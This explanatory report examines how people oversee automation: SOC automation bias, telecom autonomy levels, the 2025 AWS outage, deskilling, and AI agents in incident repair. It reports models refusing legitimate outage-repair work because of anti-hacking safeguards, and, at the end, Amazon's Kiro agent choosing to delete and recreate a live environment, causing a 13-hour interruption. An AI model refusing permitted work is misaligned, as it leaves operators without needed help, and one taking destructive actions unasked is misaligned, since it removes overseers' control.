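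In Thurner and colleagues' interviews, participants rated over-reliance on AI as the highest risk, and a few admitted that they did not always check its output. They blamed fatigue, time pressure, inexperience and the habit of trusting something that usually works. One manager said that people skip a review once because it is easier, then skip it again, until the LLM is making more of the decisions without anybody noticing. Most participants preferred that LLMs raise false alarms rather than miss attacks. One security chief said their team had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

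### Experiments on following wrong advice

Automation bias can affect only the alerts that reach an analyst. Experiments usually measure how often people accept wrong advice by asking them for an answer, showing them a machine's advice and letting them change their minds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used this method with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who had to identify a military target with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task. Training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that.

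*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that medical experts also gave up some correct answers for wrong AI advice. They judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of each tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The share of wrong advice they followed must be higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors bigger.

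Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on realistic tasks, and the three that found bias under those conditions reported much weaker effects. SOC analysts are experts with a stake in the answer, which should make them less prone to the bias. But Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate, and a good triage assistant is right nearly all the time.

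The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A SOC would create the same condition if closing an alert took one click but disagreeing with the AI required a written justification.

The form of an AI's explanation can affect how accurately people sort security alerts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 students sorted simulated alerts with AI recommendations. Their accuracy was 65% when the AI showed only its confidence, 71% when it gave a short written reason, 78% when it showed what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% when it showed a confidence bar with an optional written explanation. Novices tended to accept fluent prose too readily. The study was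 small and had no group working without AI, so it is better evidence about which explanations to prefer than about whether AI advice helps.

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. The analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study behaved much as this would predict. They barely used the assistant until the researchers had it attach screenshots of its sources, which an analyst could check at a glance. By the last four weeks, they were using it on 48% of the SOC's alerts.

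*Trusting the Tool* also reports that over-reliance falls when people have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes time, and Singh and colleagues warn that it can push people into ignoring good advice. A SOC could limit these drawbacks by hiding the AI's verdict on one alert in ten until the analyst has recorded her own. In the worked example, that would be about 51 alerts a day. The SOC could then count how often its analysts abandon a correct judgment, which neither field study measured.

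## Autonomous telecom networks: engineers set goals and handle exceptions

Security teams each decide how much their software may settle without an analyst, but telecom operators have a common scale, from Level 0, where people do all the work of running a network, to Level 5, where software does. 3GPP, the international partnership that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, defines the scale in its standard TS 28.100. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024) is the European edition of that standard. TM Forum, an association of telecom companies, has a matching scale and checks operators' claims against it.

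### Who does what at each level

3GPP sorts the work into five kinds of task. Awareness (acquiring information), analysis (which includes working out possible fixes), decision and execution roughly match the stages of a decision that Parasuraman and colleagues separated. The fifth, intent handling, starts from an intent, which is a statement of the result a network should achieve, without the steps to achieve it. A person or a system has to turn that statement into detailed rules and check afterwards whether the network met it.

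| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 Assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 Preliminary | Software | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 Intermediate | Software | Software | Both | Both | People |
| 4 Advanced | Software | Software | Software | Software | Both |
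| 5 Full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

"Both" can describe very different arrangements, because 3GPP lets the form of cooperation vary by case. At Level 3, software might propose every change for an engineer to approve, or it might decide the easy cases itself and pass on the hard ones, leaving the engineer out of the loop for most decisions.

TM Forum uses the same five kinds of task. It calls Levels 2, 3 and 4 partial, conditional and high autonomy, according to TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025). Its table also has a row showing where each level applies, with "select scenarios" at Level 4 and "all scenarios" at Level 5. A scenario combines one operation, such as managing faults, with one part of the network, such as the radio equipment. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) traces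 most of the confusion about Level 4 to this row. An operator reaches Level 4 for a particular scenario, and the rest of its network may be at much lower levels.

### One radio fault at three levels

TS 28.100 divides fault management into eleven tasks, lettered A to K. The task definitions are consistent, but the descriptions of Levels 2 and 3 attach the wrong letters to some tasks. For example, the Level 2 text labels the execution of a repair J, although the definitions make J the decision and K the execution.

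Suppose that at 2 a.m. a faulty software update makes a radio unit on a mast stop transmitting. Nearby phones switch to neighbouring masts, which become congested, and the operator receives 60 alarms.

At Level 2, software uses rules that engineers wrote to collect the alarms, drop the redundant ones, recognise a fault and identify the radio unit responsible. An engineer then works out why the unit failed, lists the possible repairs, such as restarting the unit, switching to a backup or returning to the previous software version, and picks one. The software carries out the repair, but if nobody is on duty when the unit fails, the repair is delayed until an engineer can choose it.

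At Level 3, the software also finds the cause, again by following engineers' rules, and for certain kinds of fault it chooses the repair. If failed updates are one of those kinds, the unit returns to its old software and the engineer reads about it in the morning. Otherwise, she receives a diagnosis and chooses the repair herself. People decide beforehand which faults the software may fix, and they still check whether the network meets its targets.

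At Level 4, the engineer sets a target, such as restoring service within ten minutes of a failure. The software works out its own rules for filtering alarms and for diagnosing and repairing faults, applies those rules, and reports whether it met the target. 3GPP limits Level 4 to certain scenarios, and people can still specify how the software turns targets into rules.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 changes how an engineer can correct the system. At Level 3, people write the rules, so an engineer who dislikes what the software did can find the rule responsible and rewrite it. At Level 4, the software writes the rules, and she may only be able to adjust the target.

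If a radio unit has burnt out and the mast has no spare, a technician has to replace it, whatever the network's level of autonomy. 3GPP excludes such repairs from its grading, so an operator could reach Level 5 for fault management and still send out technicians every night. The exclusion covers a lot of work. Origo's *Áramszünet, kábelszakadás, vihar* (2026), a report on the Budapest control room of the Hungarian network company 2Connect, lists power failures and damaged cables among the most common problems there. Excavators, gardeners and farm machinery all cut fibre.

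The South African operator Openserve employs more than 3,000 technicians for installations and repairs. According to *Openserve Turns to AI Fibre Sensing to Catch Cable Damage*, its software learns how a cable normally vibrates and alerts people when the pattern suggests digging nearby. If a cable breaks, traffic moves to another route automatically. In 2025 a second cable broke while crews were still dealing with the first, in an area where they needed security support, and the third route could not carry the full load. Better rerouting would not have helped much because the network lacked capacity. Openserve has since upgraded the network, a kind of planning decision that TS 28.100 does not cover.

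### Intent: somebody has to rank the goals

RFC 9315 is a document on intent from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. According to a report on network autonomy (ETSI, 2026), it treats intent as a set of high-level operational goals that people declare, and separates intent from policy. A policy is a rule such as "put a cell to sleep if its traffic falls below 2%", where a cell is the area that one antenna serves. An intent such as "use less electricity at night" leaves the method to the software.

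Autonomous networks can save operators energy. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* reports that software at the Danish operator TDC NET cut the energy needed to send a gigabyte by about 5% in the part of the network it covered, saving an estimated 800 MWh. This was the first scenario that TM Forum certified at Level 4. The German operator O2 Telefónica puts the saving in its antenna network at about 10% of electricity costs, according to RCR Wireless' *O2 Telefónica develops AI assistant for network operations* (2026).

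Problems arise when an operator sets two goals that conflict. Suppose it wants to save 30 kWh a night in a rural district while keeping a signal everywhere that has one now. Ten cells carry almost no traffic between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and putting each one to sleep for those hours saves 3 kWh. Neighbouring masts can cover for eight of them, but the other two are the only ones that reach a valley road. The software can put eight cells to sleep and save only 24 kWh, or put all ten to sleep and meet the energy goal but leave the road without a signal.

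ETSI's report mentions two ways to settle such conflicts. The operator can set priorities, and if coverage ranks above energy, the software switches off eight cells. Or the operator can give each goal a value and have the software maximise the total. At $0.20 per kWh, switching off the last two cells saves $1.20 a night. The software switches them off if an engineer has valued coverage of the valley road at $1 a night, and leaves them on if she has valued it at $5.

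Nobody approves either outcome on the night. Whoever entered $1 or $5 months earlier made the choice, perhaps without picturing a stranded driver who cannot call for help. Software could try to learn the value from traffic or complaints, but a road that few people use at night produces little of either. The harm from a missed emergency call would not appear in the data until someone had been unable to make one.

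Conflicts also arise between customers. Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) runs a 5G network in Malaysia that several mobile operators use to serve their subscribers. Developing Telecoms' *Wireless Networks* reports that DNB installed Ericsson's intent-based software in late 2023 to help manage the operators' competing needs for radio capacity. Software can apply a ranking of the operators thousands of times a day, but deciding which one should get capacity first is a commercial and contractual matter. ETSI's report describes conflicts among intents as an ongoing challenge.

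### What Level 4 covers in practice

NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned a Level 4 validation from TM Forum in June 2026. The validation covers one operation, maintaining the quality of a single service, in the fixed wireless part of the network, which delivers home broadband by radio. A key use is dealing with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades the connection.

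According to Ericsson (2026), which supplied the system, an AI agent turns the operator's goal into tasks, predicts a loss of quality, finds the cause, makes a change and undoes it if necessary. TM Forum gave the system the highest mark in all eight areas it assessed. Fixed wireless serves 800,000 homes and businesses, so even a narrow scenario can affect many people. Ducting also seems well suited to a closed loop because it recurs, sensors can detect it, and the software can reverse its adjustments.

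Ericsson's main claim is that the system works "without human intervention in the standard operational flow". A note to editors in the same announcement omits the qualification and says no human intervention is required. Telecoms Tech News suggests asking what counts as non-standard, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does. The announcement doesn't answer these questions, and the answers would show how much work is left for engineers.

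ETSI gives the example of a customer who reports that video keeps stuttering although every measurement looks normal. This case would probably fall outside a standard flow. Software that reacts to measurements would not detect the problem, so somebody has to work out what the measurements might be missing. ETSI reserves the word "autonomy" for systems that could do this themselves and then redesign their own procedures. It also describes autonomous behaviour as less predictable than automation, which is a drawback for the people supervising it.

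In December 2026 DNB announced a second Level 4 validation, this one for handling faults in its radio network. According to Voice&Data, it covers three of the five fault categories that TM Forum assesses: equipment, communications and environmental faults. DNB reports that these account for 98% of the incidents in its daily operations.

The 98% is the share of incidents that fall into the three categories, not the share that software resolves alone. Suppose DNB has 1,000 incidents a month. Twenty fall outside the categories and go to engineers. If the software also passes on one in twenty of the remaining 980, engineers receive 49 more, or 69 in total. The 98% also measures incidents rather than affected customers, so a rare fault in one of the two missing categories could cause more trouble than a hundred common ones. Humans still supervise DNB's system, and TM Forum's public list classes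 its validations as partial.

### How many operators have reached Level 4

Published adoption figures seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measure different things. TM Forum had awarded 48 certificates by November 2025, covering Levels 2, 3 and 4. In June 2026 it reported 40 validations for 17 operators. Telecoms Tech News treats these validations as Level 4 scenarios, which works out to a little over two per operator.

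An operator with 20 scenarios, two at Level 4 and 18 at Level 2, would average 2.2. Surveys that ask about whole companies therefore give much lower results. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* describes a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, in which 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. That rise amounts to two or three people and could easily be chance. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* puts most telecom companies at Levels 1 to 2 across their full range of work. An Accenture study that Fierce Network cites found even lower levels, with 79% at Level 0 or 1.

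The forecasts differ even more. TM Forum reports that 81% of operators are aiming for Level 4 or above by 2030, while in Accenture's study only 22% expected to get there. The figures are not directly comparable, because one measures aims and the other expectations, and the samples differ. TM Forum also found its own self-evaluation tool too subjective and high-level, and is working on improvements. The validations are probably more reliable because an outside body does the checking, but they cover only the scenarios an operator submits.

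Some operators set targets for their average level of autonomy. Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026) reports that Telefónica finished 2025 with 12 Level 4 use cases and plans to reach an average level of 3.75 by 2028. Telefónica defines a Level 4 use case as one that acts on an intention a person has given it. An average of 3.75 could mean that three-quarters of the work is at Level 4 and the rest at Level 3, or that a few areas are far behind the others. An operator's staffing needs depend on which is true.

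TeckNexus' *AI Agents in Telecom* tracked AI agents at 50 operators and found none that had removed human review of exceptions. At 54% of the operators, a person carries out every action that an agent recommends. At 42%, agents complete routine work alone and people step in for exceptions. TeckNexus describes people in both groups as "in the loop", but those in the second group are in the loop only for exceptions.

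The finding is limited because it covers customer service and office work as well as networks, and because TeckNexus includes only deployments it can confirm from named sources. An operator that had quietly stopped reviewing exceptions might not show up. Some systems in the tracker do run without human involvement. Virgin Media O2's voice agent, Daisy, wastes scammers' time by posing as a confused elderly person, and no human joins the call. Daisy can make mistakes without hurting a customer, which is rarely true of software that changes a network. No network agent in the tracker had reached full autonomy.

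### Level 5 and the right to overrule

Level 5 so far exists only as a definition, and 3GPP's definition leaves people more to do than the level's name suggests. They still plan the network and repair the equipment, because the standard's autonomy levels cover neither task. They also supply the goals, because 3GPP defines intent handling as translating an intent that comes from an operator or a customer.

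Telecoms Tech News describes TM Forum's Level 5 as a system that sets its own intents. Under 3GPP's wording, a person could still rank coverage above energy for the valley road, whereas a system that set its own intents could choose that ranking itself, without an engineer entering the $1 or the $5.

In ETSI's text of the standard, human supervision of repairs is optional at Level 5. But under a note to its main table, a decision that a person has reviewed takes precedence over a conflicting decision generated by the software at every level.

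This guarantees only one of the four conditions for a meaningful role, authority. If software reroutes traffic within ten seconds, an engineer has no time to review the change first and can only reverse it. To do that well, she has to know what the software did and why, and she lacks practice, like the industrial plant operators Bainbridge described.

An operator could make engineers' authority more useful by setting how long the software must wait before each kind of change. The software could put one cell to sleep at once, because an engineer can wake it in the morning. It could wait ten minutes for an objection before making a change that affects a whole region, unless customers are already cut off and the delay would do more harm than a mistake. Neither scale includes these waiting times, although they would affect an engineer's actual influence more than the difference between Levels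 4 and 5.

### Control rooms without staff

Some operators want a "dark NOC", a network operations centre (the control room) that runs without staff. TelcoTitans' *All Network Operations Centre (NOC) articles* lists BT's vision for one and early work at Orange. TM Forum gave China Mobile and Huawei an award for their dark NOC, which Journal of Cyber Policy's *Real Change, Recognized* places at Level 4, with minimal human involvement.

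Speed and volume are strong arguments for automation. Origo reports that automation at 2Connect has cut the time for detecting and analysing some network events from ten minutes to ten seconds. During a winter storm in January 2026, when more than a million people in the United States lost power, T-Mobile's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected. At five minutes each, engineers would have needed 2,500 hours of work to make them, too long to finish before the storm ended.

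According to Fierce Network, China Mobile credits Level 4 with cutting its back-office operations and maintenance staff by more than 30% and average repair times by 30%. Some operators estimate that software could resolve 95% of trouble tickets by itself. These figures come from companies describing their own projects, but the direction is believable because much of fault handling is repetitive. Even with the cut China Mobile reports, roughly 70% of those staff would remain.

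Operators keep people involved first because they need to be able to account for what an AI agent does. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if it cannot show what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. An operator that cuts off a hospital's phone lines will have to explain the cause, and saying only that the agent decided to do it would be a poor explanation. Lam (2026), in *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS*, observes that many operators have automation trials that look compelling in controlled conditions but cannot move to live networks. This is consistent with the shortage of public evidence about AI agents that make changes to networks.

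Old equipment is a second reason. In Agile Telco (2026), the editor George Malim writes that the industry is a long way from unstaffed control rooms. Control rooms depend on many systems that do not all work well with AI, and few operators trust AI agents to work alone. Malim does expect small local centres to run unstaffed while people move to higher-level ones. Telefónica's technology chief, Andrea Folgueiras, says in TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* that an operator cannot be autonomous with a process it built ten years ago. The company is retraining its staff as it redesigns its old processes.

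Computer Weekly's *AI-driven operating model key to cloud-native, autonomous networks* explains a framework from the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), a group of operators, suppliers and research institutes. The framework has five levels of AI adoption, from early experiments to networks that agents run, and sets out the technology, skills and working culture an operator needs at each level. The 3GPP levels grade which tasks the software performs, while NGMN's grade whether the organisation is ready for it to do so, which is closer to the question a cautious operator faces. In August 2026 NGMN added that AI agents need agreed approaches to explanation, governance and human oversight before operators can use them at scale.

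People also coordinate the response to major failures, including failures of the automation itself. At 2Connect, network engineers, field crews and the staff who inform customers hold a joint emergency meeting when a serious fault occurs. The Czech operator O2 has a crisis team that meets for major outages, natural disasters and blackouts. SMARTmania's *Místo, které nikdy nespí* reports that O2 moved its control centre into its Prague headquarters so that people could work together in person more easily during a crisis. About 40 specialists staff the centre around the clock. O2 wants AI to help group thousands of related events into single incidents, but for now uses it only to deal with customers' problems.

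Both companies opened these rooms in 2026, while others in the industry were talking about empty ones. Neither depends entirely on its room, though. O2's specialists can work from home on secure laptops, and 2Connect's emergency meetings usually take place online, with some engineers joining from the road. An operator could empty its control room and still employ everyone who worked there. A better measure of a network's autonomy would be how often the software wakes an engineer at night and how long the engineer then needs to understand the problem.

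## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025: people repair the automation

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, software updates the network addresses of the largest services around the clock, and engineers rarely need to step in. In October 2025 this software deleted the addresses of a database that much of AWS relies on, and then could not restore them. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Signal, Slack and Zoom among the thousands of services that stopped working or had problems. The outage lasted more than 14 hours, and much of the engineers' work was to slow the automation down or switch it off.

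### How software kept the addresses current

Computers connect to each other using numerical addresses, but people and programs mostly use names. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory for turning names into addresses. If the directory has no address for a service, nobody can make a new connection to it, even if the service is running normally.

The database was DynamoDB, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Hundreds of load balancers there spread its incoming requests over many servers. The directory has to change whenever AWS adds capacity or equipment fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so it depends on automation to keep them current.

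Two programs did the work. The Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan listing which load balancers to use and how much traffic to send to each. The Enactor then copied the latest plan into the directory. Three copies of the Enactor ran in separate groups of data centres, so the others could keep working if one failed.

### How the addresses vanished

Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, provides an automatic transcript of a later talk by Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, which fills gaps in the official summary. With the made-up plan numbers that Howard used, the failure went like this:

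1. One Enactor picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts work. Only one Enactor at a time may change an address. This one fails to get its turn several times in a row and falls far behind.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans, and a second Enactor quickly applies plan 145 to every address.
3. The second Enactor starts a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
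4. The first Enactor finally gets its turn at DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. It does not repeat the check it made at the start.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. By now that is the plan in use, so every address behind DynamoDB's main name in the region disappears.

Programmers call this a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The outage could still have been short, because the next plan would normally have filled the gap. But with each update, the Enactor also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that an operator could easily go back to it. This time there was no plan to point to, and the code could not handle that, so every further update failed and people had to step in.

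### What engineers did by hand

All times are Pacific, three hours behind Virginia.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, 19 October | DynamoDB's addresses vanish |
| 12:38 AM, 20 October | Engineers trace the problem to DNS |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key tools |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the DNS records, and customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
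| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit requests for new servers and start restarting the system that manages them |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off a safety mechanism that is removing healthy equipment |
| 1:50 PM | New servers start and connect normally |
| 2:20 PM | The last of the main services recovers |

Amazon's engineers took 50 minutes to find the cause and another 107 to fix it. At Alibaba, the fix usually took about two minutes once engineers had confirmed the cause. Howard gave several reasons for the delay. Hundreds of alarms went off for his team alone. One pointed directly at the cause, but it got lost among the rest, and sorting through them took 15 minutes. The team had prepared for updates stopping, but many of its repair tools worked through the Enactor, the part that had broken. The records also had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed tired people reading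 them in the middle of the night.

The database was back by 2:40 AM, but other systems were not. AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, and the software that manages its physical machines has to check each one every few minutes. Those checks used DynamoDB. While the database was down, the software gradually lost track of the machines, and when the database returned, the software tried to reconnect to all of them at once. There were so many that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue, so the software made no progress. AWS had no recovery procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they got the software working again by holding back new requests and restarting selected parts of the system.

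A backlog of network settings then left new servers running but unable to connect properly. Automatic health checks tested these servers too early, marked healthy equipment as failed, and took it out of service. When a later check succeeded, they put it back. The extra load slowed the checks and led the software to remove more capacity. Engineers stopped this by turning the mechanism off. Some customers' data warehouses did not recover until the early hours of 21 October.

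At 5:38 AM, engineers finished switching off the Planner and Enactor in every AWS region. They did not yet know exactly what had gone wrong, but they knew it could happen in any region. Switching the programs off froze the existing addresses, which was safe because AWS adds capacity well before it needs it. The team had a fix by 22 October and had the automation running again worldwide by 28 October.

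AWS also announced protections against applying a wrong plan, a limit on the capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and a test of the recovery process that had collapsed. Howard said the team was dividing DynamoDB into separate units, each with its own DNS management, so that one bad update could not take down a whole region.

### Meta's engineers could not get in

Meta, then called Facebook, had a similar problem on 4 October 2021. According to Facebook (2021), a routine maintenance command, meant to measure spare capacity, cut all the connections between the company's data centres. An audit program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Meta's DNS servers were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, and they all did. According to Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, it looked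 to outsiders as if someone had "pulled the cables".

The engineers' normal and backup connections to the data centres were both down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Some engineers had to go to the data centres, where Facebook's security made it hard to enter the buildings and alter the equipment. They had the skill and formal authority to repair the network, but could do little until they were inside. Facebook still considered the strict security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

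### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in 1983. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and operators often get little support for them. The EC2 repair is a good example, since the engineers had to work out the procedure while carrying it out.

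The operator also starts without knowing the current state of the system. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An engineer just woken by an alarm has had no such preparation. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a problem until it is out of control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. But in the AWS system, one Enactor fell further behind while customers noticed nothing, and when the addresses vanished, the directory returned an empty answer with no error message.

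Bainbridge's third point is that skills fade without use and develop only when people act on a process and see the results. She reported a worry that the first people to supervise an automated plant were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would not have.

The AWS outage is good evidence for her first two points but not for the third. Nothing in either account suggests that the engineers had lost skill. They were delayed by a flood of alarms, broken tools and unreadable names, and then solved a problem that nobody had planned for. *The ironies of human factors (2025)* argues that specialists in human factors tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though most of their solutions depend on it. The EC2 repair supports that view, because the engineers had no procedure to follow and had to work out a solution themselves.

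### Measuring lost skill

Much of the recent evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the researchers could see how the same doctors performed without it.

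In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed per examination.

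The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they could not randomise the order of the two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, makes a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues.

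*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

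Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. An engineer in an outage is in the Polish doctors' position. The automation works every day until it fails, so the engineer has no months without it in which to regain the skill before needing it.

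The comparison is weak in other ways. Spotting a growth on a screen is a visual task that a doctor may repeat several times a day, while diagnosing an outage means reasoning about a system that may never have failed that way before. Engineers also design and change the systems they repair, which keeps some of their knowledge fresh, but they have far fewer chances to practise. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant who put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in the last year, roughly the length of this outage, and about eight hours in the four years before.

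### Keeping the skill

Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general ways of solving problems.

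Meta's version of this is a "storm" drill, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills helped during its 2021 outage. Power use in individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and bringing everything back at once could have caused new crashes, but engineers knew from the drills how to increase the load gradually. However, Meta had never practised losing the whole network between its data centres, and the drills had not prepared the engineers for being locked out.

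A drill in which all the usual tools work would not have helped much in either outage. AWS could run a drill with the Enactor disabled, and Meta could run one that starts with engineers at the door of a data centre. Howard also raised the question of whether AWS should send urgent DNS changes through a separate, faster route. A route that engineers use only in emergencies might not work when they need it, whereas they test a shared route every day by using it for all changes.

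Drills matter more as incidents become rarer, because engineers get less practice with real ones. The game company Krafton had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in roughly the first five months of 2026, according to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. If eight engineers shared the work equally, each would have handled about 13 incidents in 2024 and three in those months of 2026.

### Could better checking or AI agents do the repairs?

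One could object that AWS needed people only because its software was faulty. Better checking would have caught the race condition, and an AI agent could have fixed it.

After the outage, Howard's team built a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system can reach, and used software to search it for states that break the rules. The original design turned out to be correct, but the code had drifted from it over the years. Amazon's AI assistant, Amazon Q, compared the model with the code that had been running and found the differences that led to the failure. If AWS had compared the two regularly, it would probably have prevented the outage.

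People still had to judge the results, because some differences came only from simplifications in the model. Checking also covers only what somebody thought to model. The EC2 collapse involved another system and a level of load that AWS had not tested, and Meta's audit program was itself a check that failed.

AI agents have become much better at repairs during 2026. One test, SREGym, injects faults into live software for an agent to find and fix. The best agents had repaired up to 78.5% of the faults, but in October *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Devin agent scored 100% on a version of the test, SREGym-Lite. At one customer, AngelList, the agent handles half of all incidents from start to finish on its own.

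Agents do worse on harder tests. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 20 incidents in realistic business software. A repair counted only if the service kept working under load, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent had not damaged data or exceeded its permitted scope. The best agent succeeded 64.3% of the time. Some models refused the work because of their safeguards against hacking, which would be a serious problem during an outage. Fu and colleagues also cite a database test in which human specialists safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

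*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the AWS outage because many faults are active at once. It injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any time. Agents earned a third of the credit for each fault by linking it to the right alerts, a third by locating it and a third by repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was active. An agent that linked every fault to the right alerts and located it, but repaired none, would have scored 67. The test was deliberately more intense than a normal hour, and each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes. The agents ran on only two models, and stronger models might do considerably better.

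Most companies that have described their practice let the agent investigate but leave the decision to a person. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that goes off at Amazon's Kiro service at 2:33 AM. Less than 14 minutes later the agent has a diagnosis and a recommendation, and the engineer replies with one sentence. Krafton does not let AI take actions that are hard to undo. On DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), the software founder Nawaz Dhandala said he would now let an agent take the first call, which he would not have done six months earlier, but a person still reviews the fix.

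Agents can also mistake an effect for a cause. When Howard's team asked Amazon Q what had started the outage, it identified a failure at 11:49 PM, a minute after the addresses had vanished. This still narrowed the search, but Howard said, "Judgment is still required here." In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes the same weakness and a risk that handing over this work will erode engineers' expertise. The Kiro engineer who replies with one sentence at 2:46 AM gets little practice at investigating. Hiding the agent's answer at first on some alarms, as a SOC could do with its analysts, would restore some of that practice.

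Better models would fix many of these weaknesses, but they would not solve a problem that AWS and Meta shared. Their repair tools depended on the systems that had failed. An agent that ran in Northern Virginia and stored its notes in DynamoDB would have failed too. AWS could run the agent elsewhere, with separate access that did not rely on the broken DNS records, much as it tried to give the Enactor as few dependencies as possible. Even then, an agent could not have physically entered Meta's data centres.

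## Amazon's AI coding tools: a person approves the change

Amazon's engineers use AI agents that write code and can also change the live systems the code runs on. One is Kiro, which Amazon Web Services launched in July 2025. The usual safeguard is for the agent to propose a change and wait for a person to approve it. Amazon's AI tools played some part in failures at the company in December 2025 and March 2026, but Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how large that part was.

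### The deleted environment

In mid-December, two months after the outage in Northern Virginia, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that shows customers what they are spending. According to the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running software and its settings. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

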